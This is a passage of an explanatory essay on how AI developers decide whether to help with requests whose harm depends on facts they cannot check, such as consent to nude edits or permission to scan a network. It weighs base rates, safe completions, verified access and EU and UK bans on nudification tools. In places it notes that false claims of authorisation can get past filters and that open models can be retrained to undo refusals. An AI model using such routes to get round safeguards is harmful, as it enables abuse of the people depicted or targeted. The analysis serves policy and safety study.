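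In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for the network scanner and 500 of them, or 5%, are malicious. If 60% of the honest users and 60% of the malicious ones add that their employer has authorised the test, that group contains 5,700 honest users and 300 malicious ones. Malicious users still make up 5% of it, so the added claim doesn't help the filter tell who is malicious.

What matters is how much more often one group offers the reason than the other. In terms of odds, meaning the number of malicious users for each honest one,

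odds after the reason = odds before × (share of malicious users who give it / share of honest users who give it)

If the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If only 30% of the malicious users claimed authorisation, the malicious share of claimants would fall to about 2.6%. But if the claim brings better answers, more malicious users have a reason to make it, and the share moves back towards 5%.

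A check that is hard to pass without real credentials works differently. Suppose 80% of honest users and 1% of malicious ones pass it. The last column shows the threshold given by the cost rule from the intimate-image example. Refusing is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least that many times as bad as a wrong refusal.

| What the developer has | Honest users | Malicious users | Malicious share | Refuse if a harmful answer is at least |
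|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 19 times as bad |
| A claim of authorisation | 5,700 | 300 | 5% | 19 times as bad |
| A passed check | 7,600 | 5 | 0.07% | 1,520 times as bad |
| A failed check | 1,900 | 495 | 21% | 4 times as bad |

If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the developer should refuse users who merely claim authorisation and help those who pass the check. But 1,900 honest users fail the check, and they make up almost four out of five of those who fail.

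An admission of bad intent is strong evidence even if nobody checks it, because people who mean no harm rarely make one. If ten malicious users and one harmless joker write that they want to break into a stranger's network, 91% of them are malicious.

Claims that make an answer more cautious are also fairly safe to accept. A user who mentions heavy debts or a history of depression usually has little to gain by lying, and a false claim mainly leads to an answer that is more careful than necessary. Most of the context in *Safe for Whom?* is of this kind. But a claim of authorisation can get a user an answer that the filter would otherwise block, so a malicious user has a reason to make it falsely.

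A user's stated reason can improve the answer even when it proves nothing about the user. Someone who asks for a network scanner and says it is for a small office can get a simpler program with suitable settings. The developer can use the reason to decide what kind of answer would be useful, and base the decision about whether to help on something else.

### Limiting the detail of the answer

One alternative is to assess how much harm an answer could do, whoever receives it. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives an example of why that judgment is difficult. A user who asks how much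 energy is needed to ignite a firework display might be preparing for a holiday or building explosives.

The older method was sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same details about igniting pyrotechnic material. It answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more sinister. GPT-5 gave no figures even for the engineering version, but it directed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data and offered a general circuit model.

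During training, one model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose, using invented scores, that the policy treats a ready-made attack script as a serious violation. The script might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of how scanning works, with advice on getting permission, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The explanation gets the highest reward, so the model learns to give partial help rather than the script or a refusal.

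Intent still plays some part. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that it would give to others. For everyone else, the decision depends on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do wrong, for example by giving step-by-step instructions or solving a practical problem. An output classifier can assess this much better than it can assess authorisation, because the practical detail is in the text.

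To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

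GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of them, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A developer can't expect to stop every malicious user when intent is hidden, so it helps to reduce what each one gains.

The loss to honest users is harder to measure. The automated comparison scored helpfulness only for answers that graders had judged safe. If o3 gave a tester a complete script and the grader called it unsafe, that answer did not count toward the helpfulness average, however useful it was to the tester. The figures therefore leave out some of the detail that the new method removes.

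A separate study partly answers this concern. Human reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, and 87% of the old method's. But the prompts were a mix of harmless and malicious requests, and the reviewers were not security testers trying to finish a job. They may have found a general explanation helpful when it would be no use to someone who needs working code.

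### One policy for everyone who might send the message

A developer can also have a model choose the best response for everyone who might send a message, rather than guess who sent it. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the company uses in training. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic asks it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, and to consider which response would be best overall.

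For some tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

The same comparison of benefit and damage applies to a group of senders. Suppose the network scanner is worth 1 unit to each of the 9,500 honest users, and each of the 500 malicious ones would do 10 units of extra damage with it. The benefit is 9,500 and the damage 5,000, so Claude should provide it. If each malicious user would do 100 units of extra damage, the total would be 50,000 and Claude should refuse. Only extra damage counts because anyone can download a free network scanner, so an intruder may gain little from another one. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could fail the same test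 even if almost every sender were honest.

Where a chatbot is deployed can change whether it should refuse, because it changes who is likely to be asking. If a security company gives the chatbot only to its own staff, perhaps one user in 1,000 is malicious. Refusal then makes sense only if a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, compared with 19 times on the public site. The deployment is better evidence of who is asking than a sentence in the prompt, as long as the company controls who can log in.

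An unverified excuse doesn't get around the policy. It creates a slightly different message with its own group of senders, but if honest and malicious people use the excuse at the same rate, the malicious share of that group is the same as it was without the excuse.

The approach makes the trade-off explicit, but everyone who sends the same message still gets the same treatment, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The result also depends on an estimate of how many senders are malicious, and the remaining disagreements in the Cisco study suggest that models estimate this differently. A developer could supply a figure based on past misuse, but that figure would leave out undetected misuse.

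The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but it doesn't measure how closely Claude follows the approach or whether the approach works better than judging each user's intent. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same request in settings with different known shares of malicious users and checking whether its answers change at the right point.

### Checking who the user is

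Verified access lets a developer treat two people differently when they send the same request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme for security workers follows the same principle.

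In the invented example, the check gives 7,600 honest users the full scanner and lets through only five malicious ones. No filter that receives only the request and the answer could do this. The check relies on evidence from outside the conversation, like the identity documents and signed releases that some adult sites require before they publish a video.

Neither the 80% nor the 1% is a measurement. A developer could estimate the 80% by following up with rejected applicants to find out how many had legitimate work to do. The 1% is much harder, because a malicious applicant with convincing credentials looks like an honest one until someone catches them. If 5% of malicious users passed instead of 1%, 25 of them would have full access instead of five.

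A check will probably fail some kinds of honest people more often than others. A large security company can easily show what it does, but a student, a freelance tester or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them. Some of these people do the same defensive work with less money. A developer can reduce the harm to them by giving unverified users the limited answer that safe completions provide and reserving the working script for those who pass. The 1,900 honest users and 495 malicious users who fail would then get some help, but not the working script.

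Verifying who a user is also does little to show whether a particular task is authorized. A tester's identity and employer may be genuine even though the client never agreed to the scan, or agreed to a scan of one server but not the whole network. For risky work, the developer could ask for evidence about the task, such as proof that the user controls the system under test. An owner can often prove this by placing a file specified by the developer on the server. An outside tester would need the owner's help to do so, which would give the developer evidence of the owner's permission.

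Even that evidence covers only the present, since the tester can keep the script and misuse it later. Verification still has some value, because the developer may have a record of who received the script. That record may deter people who would lose their job or face prosecution if someone traced an attack to them, but it does less to deter someone who gained access with a stolen identity.

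## Should developers build filters around harms they cannot verify?

A developer who can't find out whether a woman agreed to an edit of her photo, or whether a network's owner agreed to a scan, still has to decide how to handle the request. The developer can block everything that looks like the harm, filter only harms that are visible in the content, obtain the missing fact, or keep the tool off the market, and each option has serious defenders. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it arises because people have different harms in mind. Someone could consistently favour both a ban on tools that undress people in photos and open access to security code.

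### Block the whole visible category

A presumption of non-consent treats a visible category of content as non-consensual unless there is evidence of consent. The Oversight Board applies one to AI-generated sexualized impersonation. Qiwei and colleagues would only restrict or review such pictures, while the Privacy Commissioner of Canada favoured blocking Grok's sexualized deepfakes completely.

The best argument for this approach is Qiwei and colleagues' point that a platform can often undo a temporary restriction, but not the harm of leaving abuse online. On the invented site, removing an uncaptioned image made sense only if a miss was about 70 times as bad as a wrong removal. If hiding the image for a few days does a tenth as much damage as removing it permanently, then hiding it makes sense if a miss is about seven times as bad as a wrong permanent removal.

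That calculation assumes that the site learns something while the picture is hidden. If nobody comes forward, the chance that the picture is non-consensual is still 1.4%. If a reviewer then restores it, hiding it has only delayed any abuse, and if they don't, the restriction becomes permanent. Even a temporary restriction can cause permanent losses, because a performer whose pictures disappear during the week she is advertising them doesn't get those sales back.

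The presumption therefore works best for a narrow category. On the invented site, 80% of synthetic images of real people were non-consensual, compared with 2% of intimate images in general. The Board declined to extend the presumption to all intimate images.

When an image generator wrongly refuses a request, the user loses no existing work and may be able to make the picture another way. But people rarely appeal a chatbot's refusal, so the developer may never learn how many refusals were mistakes.

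### Filter only what the content shows

Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made the opposite case in *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* (2020). Human rights law disfavors prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of judging it afterwards. Llansó argues that a more accurate filter would not solve this problem, because people would still need a machine's approval before speaking. Her objection applies to upload filters in general, but it is strongest when the filter lacks the fact that would justify the block. On this view, questions of consent should be settled after publication, through reports and the courts.

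People who publish lawful nudity have the most to lose from over-blocking, the removal or refusal of legitimate content by a filter. Artists' campaigns such as Don't Delete Art have long objected to social networks removing nudes. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that adult performers fear new British restrictions could criminalise consensual material, and that platforms have already removed large amounts of content. Those restrictions concern pornography in general rather than NCII, but they show that platforms may respond to legal risk by removing more than the law requires.

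The main reply is that reporting and court action come too late. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They criticise European rules for depending on victims to find and report the material.

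The headline figure covers more than manipulated sexual images. Only eight members, all women, were depicted in such images online at the time. Another category covered 22 members whose biographies or portraits appeared beside a link to an undressing tool, and others covered search results for pages that might no longer exist or might never have existed. But those 22 cases show the weakness of waiting for a report, because a page with a politician's portrait and a link to an undressing tool may not yet contain a manipulated image for her to report.

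The doctrine of prior restraint also applies mainly to governments. A company that declines to draw a picture doesn't stop anyone from publishing one. The objection is stronger when a law compels the company to refuse, as European law now does in some cases.

### What a court can find out

Criminal law can make consent decisive because a court hears evidence that no filter receives. In England and Wales, Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, created an offence of making a "purported intimate image" of an adult, which is roughly a fake that looks like a photograph or film of that person. The prosecution has to establish three things:

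- the defendant intentionally created the image
- the person shown did not consent to its creation
- the defendant did not reasonably believe that she consented

According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology law, this offence and a companion offence of requesting such an image came into force on 6 February 2026.

Suppose a woman tells her partner that he may make such pictures, then changes her mind and sends a message withdrawing her consent, which he never receives. He makes another picture the next day. She did not consent to it, but a court that read their messages might find that he reasonably believed she did. An image generator would get the same photograph and instruction whether or not he had received her message.

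Countries differ on which acts are criminal and what the offender must have intended. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares their laws. Most of the laws it covers punish distribution, while a smaller but growing number also punish creation. Some of the newer offences depend on consent and don't require proof of a motive.

| Place | Act | What matters besides the act | Maximum prison term |
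|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Ireland | Distributing or publishing | No consent, and intent to harm or recklessness about harm | 7 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing | No knowledge or consent | 1 year |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting | Wilfulness and no consent | 5 years |

South Korea goes further and also punishes people who buy, save or watch sexually explicit deepfakes, with up to three years in prison.

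Courts can't always determine whether an image shows a real person either. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes someone caught with an AI-generated intimate image in a country where possessing NCII is illegal. If the woman in the picture is fictional, the image isn't NCII. The paper cites research in which synthetic faces from six systems could be matched to real faces in the training data, and other research in which people and software disagreed about whether two faces showed the same person. A program may therefore match a generated face to a real woman when a jury would not, or the reverse.

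Courts also need a suspect, and they act after someone has made the image. They can deter and punish, but a developer who leaves questions of consent entirely to them accepts that the tool will produce some abuse.

### Verify the missing fact

Developers can also obtain the evidence before acting. The Integrity Institute's proposals to register faces and require people who post content to prove consent would do this, as did OpenAI's opt-in recordings for Sora. This approach is attractive because it lets a developer treat identical requests differently depending on who sends them.

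The main reply concerns privacy, which was one of the Oversight Board's reasons for rejecting face matching, even for people who opted in. One problem is that to find one registered woman in new uploads, a platform has to analyse the faces of everyone else in them, whether or not they opted in or even have an account. A check that runs only when someone asks for a nude edit of a photograph affects far fewer people, but it creates a record of the request.

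Good evidence of consent also requires more than a face match. *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* (Blum-Dumontet, 2026) describes French practice, under which someone who wants to share a picture must explain where, why and for how long. Permission to post a photograph in a Facebook group doesn't cover using it in an advertising campaign. A developer who verified consent to this standard would have to keep the terms as well as the signature, and check each new use against them.

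### Withhold the tool

If nobody can verify consent easily, a government can stop companies from supplying tools that produce the abuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on some of these tools to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as Article 5(1)(ba), which has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or showing the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person's consent to that creation or alteration is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

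Taken alone, that wording could catch almost any capable image generator. A further paragraph narrows it. A company may not supply a system if either of these is true:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

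The ban on use applies only to deployers (people or organisations using the system under their own authority) whose purpose is to make such material.

The regulation's explanatory recitals state that companies may still develop the technical capability. The law therefore restricts how they supply it, and it leaves out several kinds of picture and edit:

- pictures that show no identifiable person
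- cartoonish or physically impossible bodies
- realistic partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts
- edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit, such as brightening it
- medical use by professionals when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency

The exception for brightening would protect the adult performer whose publicity photograph the face-comparison check wrongly flagged. The exception for partial nudity is more troubling, because it probably covers many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of women without their consent. It wouldn't cover those that show exposed buttocks, which count as intimate parts.

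The recitals call for a tool designed to make nudes of real people to be distributed in a way that reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown. A company could therefore lawfully sell such a tool if it could prove consent. For a general image editor, the recitals list possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering results. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely.

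A company can satisfy the law by refusing every nude edit of a real person, so its filter doesn't need to detect consent. The penalties give it good reason to refuse. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, while a company faces no comparable penalty for refusing a woman who wants to edit her own photograph.

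### Objections to the European ban

The ban on undressing tools moved through the legislature quickly. It was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents national governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent ban. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups, calls the new prohibitions rushed and objects that legislators bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. It also complains that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. These objections concern the process and gaps in the law, and they don't show that a ban on undressing tools is wrong.

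AlgorithmWatch (2026), one of the nine groups, had earlier made the more substantive argument that a ban could overreach, especially for open-source AI. It argued that developers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems don't explicitly facilitate sexualized deepfakes, should not be liable when others misuse those systems or break their safeguards. The final text partly addresses this concern. It calls for "reasonable" measures, and under the recitals, authorities should consider how a developer released the system, including open-source release.

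The EU's legislators accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression. They defend it as narrow because it covers realistic pictures of identifiable people, applies only to edits that make a picture more explicit, and permits anything the person agreed to. This answers Llansó's objection better in law than in practice, because a cautious company may block consensual pictures that the law allows.

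### British law and the ban's first days

British law targets suppliers of undressing tools as well as the people who use them to make a picture. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds an offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and gives 29 June as the date it takes effect, although parts of a British Act often start on different dates. On 15 October the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published police guidance on this and related provisions, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

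The first evidence on the European ban is discouraging. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an analysis with Benjamin Shultz, reported that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online the day the ban took effect. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. NewsIreland.EU puts the leading sites' traffic at over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU.

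The researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report, eight sites removed some of her clothing and six fully undressed her without payment. The sites' only check on consent was a box for the user to tick.

The woman was invented, so undressing her violated nobody's consent. A site that required proof of her consent would still have refused the request, because nobody could have supplied it.

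A check on the first day of the EU's ban on nudification apps can't show whether the ban will work. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban that day. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. Nudification sites are very easy to use. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that the first few pictures are free and that registration takes only an email address.

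### Undressing a person and scanning a network

The cost rule can show why the same developer might refuse one kind of request and help with another. Suppose 10,000 people ask an image editor to undress a person in a photograph, 10,000 others ask a chatbot for a network scanner, and 5% of the requests in each group are harmful. Refusing everyone in a group is then better than helping everyone only if a harmful answer is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The 5% figure is probably far too low for undressing requests on a public site, but using it for both groups makes their other differences easier to see.

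The developer can also check everyone and help only those who pass. As in the earlier example, 80% of honest users pass and 1% of the others do. The remaining numbers are invented too. One unit is the harm done by one wrong refusal.

| | Undressing a person | Network scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage from each harmful answer | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of each check | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total cost of helping everyone | 50,000 | 5,000 |
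| Total cost of refusing everyone | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Total cost of checking everyone | 12,400 | 2,950 |

The least harmful policy is to refuse all requests to undress a person and to check everyone who asks for a scanner. If no check were available, the developer should still refuse the undressing requests but give the scanner to everyone who asks for it.

Severity and reversibility explain the difference in damage. An undressed picture is itself the abuse, and the woman can't recall the copies. A scanner only finds weaknesses, so an intruder still has to break in, and the network's owner may repair the flaw first. Free scanners are also easy to find. Other security code can do more damage. If the user wants a working attack on hospital software, the extra damage might be 1,000 units, and refusing everyone would be much better than helping everyone. Checking would still be slightly better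 than refusing, at 7,900 units against 9,500. If the extra damage were above about 1,320 units, the five malicious users who pass the check would do so much damage that the developer should refuse even people who pass.

The best policy for pictures can change if lawful uses are valuable enough. Most people who want a nude of themselves can take a photograph, so it may be fair to count a wrong refusal as one unit of loss. But a surgeon might need a realistic picture of a patient's body after reconstruction. If every honest request were of this kind and each wrong refusal counted as ten units, the total loss would be 95,000 units from refusing everyone and 29,500 from checking everyone, and checking would be the best policy. This fits the European rule, which allows medical applications that show intimate parts if the patient consents.

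The burden of verification matters just as much. A security company can prove what it does with ordinary business documents. To prove consent to an undressed picture, a woman may have to give her face and perhaps her identity documents to a company that also holds nude pictures of her. The table therefore sets the burden of checking her as high as that of refusing her. If a check on her own phone could confirm that she was the person in the photograph and store nothing, the burden might fall below 0.71 units, making checking better than refusing.

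So privacy engineers could change which policy is best without making any classifier more accurate. Better evidence about users could change it too. In the exchanges with Grok, 48% of the edits would have been non-consensual even on a generous assumption, so there is much less to gain from helping everyone than there is at the 5% in the table.

### When the dangerous picture shows no nudity

Blocking a visible category of image, such as nudity, works only if that category contains most of the harm. Nudity often does, but some pictures endanger women who are fully dressed. Blum-Dumontet, who works for Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of gender-based violence, describes its research on Pakistan and the Pakistani diaspora. A woman can lose a marriage, a career or her life over a photograph that shows her sitting beside a man other than her husband, or without the hijab she normally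 wears. In Britain, a stalker posted Charlotte Hooper's ordinary selfies on pornographic sites, where men wrote explicit comments about them.

A filter for this kind of harm would block far more harmless content than harmful content. Suppose a social network receives ten million pictures of a woman beside a man, and 100 of them put the woman in danger. Blocking them all would make sense only if a miss were about 100,000 times as bad as a wrong removal. Some people would accept that ratio when the danger is murder, but the network would have to hide almost ten million harmless pictures to stop 100 dangerous ones. Relying on reports would lead to far fewer wrong removals. If all 100 women reported their pictures and people made another 100 false reports, half of the reported pictures would be dangerous.

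A generator has an advantage here because it receives the request to change the picture. It could refuse to remove a hijab from an uploaded photograph and still generate other pictures of women with uncovered hair. It would sometimes refuse a woman who wanted to see herself without her hijab. The European ban doesn't require this refusal, because hair isn't an intimate part.

Blum-Dumontet wants platforms to decide what to remove by asking whether there was consent instead of whether the content is explicit. That test fits the harm better, and it makes platforms rely more on reports because consent can't be judged by looking at the content. Laws based on consent also need exceptions. The French rules described in the article exempt news events, public officials at work and pictures of historical value. Denmark's planned right to one's own likeness exempts satire and parody unless the imitation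 is misinformation that could cause serious specific harm.

A French law shows how hard such exceptions are to write. As Blum-Dumontet describes it, Article 226-8 of the criminal code bans sharing a deepfake without consent unless the manipulation is obvious or clearly labelled. Someone who shared a clearly labelled deepfake of a woman without her hijab might therefore not violate the article, even though her relatives might still punish her.

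### People who use a different tool

A filter applies only to the service that runs it. If a well-known image editor blocks a request to undress a colleague in a photo, the user can go to one of the sites that stayed online after the ban, or download a model and run it without a filter.

A refusal prevents less harm if abusers go elsewhere, but it may still be worthwhile. In the undressing example, refusing everyone is better than helping everyone until about 81% of the refused abusers get an equally harmful picture elsewhere. If 48% of the requests were non-consensual, as in the generous reading of the Grok exchanges, that threshold would be about 99%. Someone who types a request under a stranger's photograph because the button is there may not bother to find another site, while a stalker probably will. The share who go elsewhere is unknown, and it may differ a great deal between these two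 groups.

Shultz and colleagues conclude that regulators should look beyond the largest platforms, because most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve, and search engines to drop every result from a domain that authorities have seized. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* likewise treats making such images as a governance problem in its own right, alongside distributing them.

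A payment company can't tell whether the woman in a particular picture agreed to it, but it can test the site with a picture of an invented woman, as the researchers did, and stop serving the site if the only safeguard is a tick box. This works for a site that exists to undress people, but less well for a general image model that anyone can download, because most of the model's uses may be harmless and its developer can't see what people do with their copies.

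Shultz and colleagues want the European rules to cover the misuse of such open models, while AlgorithmWatch wants to protect developers who took reasonable precautions. Both could accept a duty to clean the training data and train the model to refuse before release. They differ more over what happens after release, when someone with technical skill can retrain the model to undo its refusals and others can use the altered copy without that skill. The test in the European ban is whether abuse is possible "without requiring significant technical modification", which may protect the original developer but not a company that supplies the altered copy.

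The ban on use may not apply to a man who runs that copy at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. To hold him responsible, the authorities would need a criminal offence such as the one in England and Wales, and someone would first have to find the picture.
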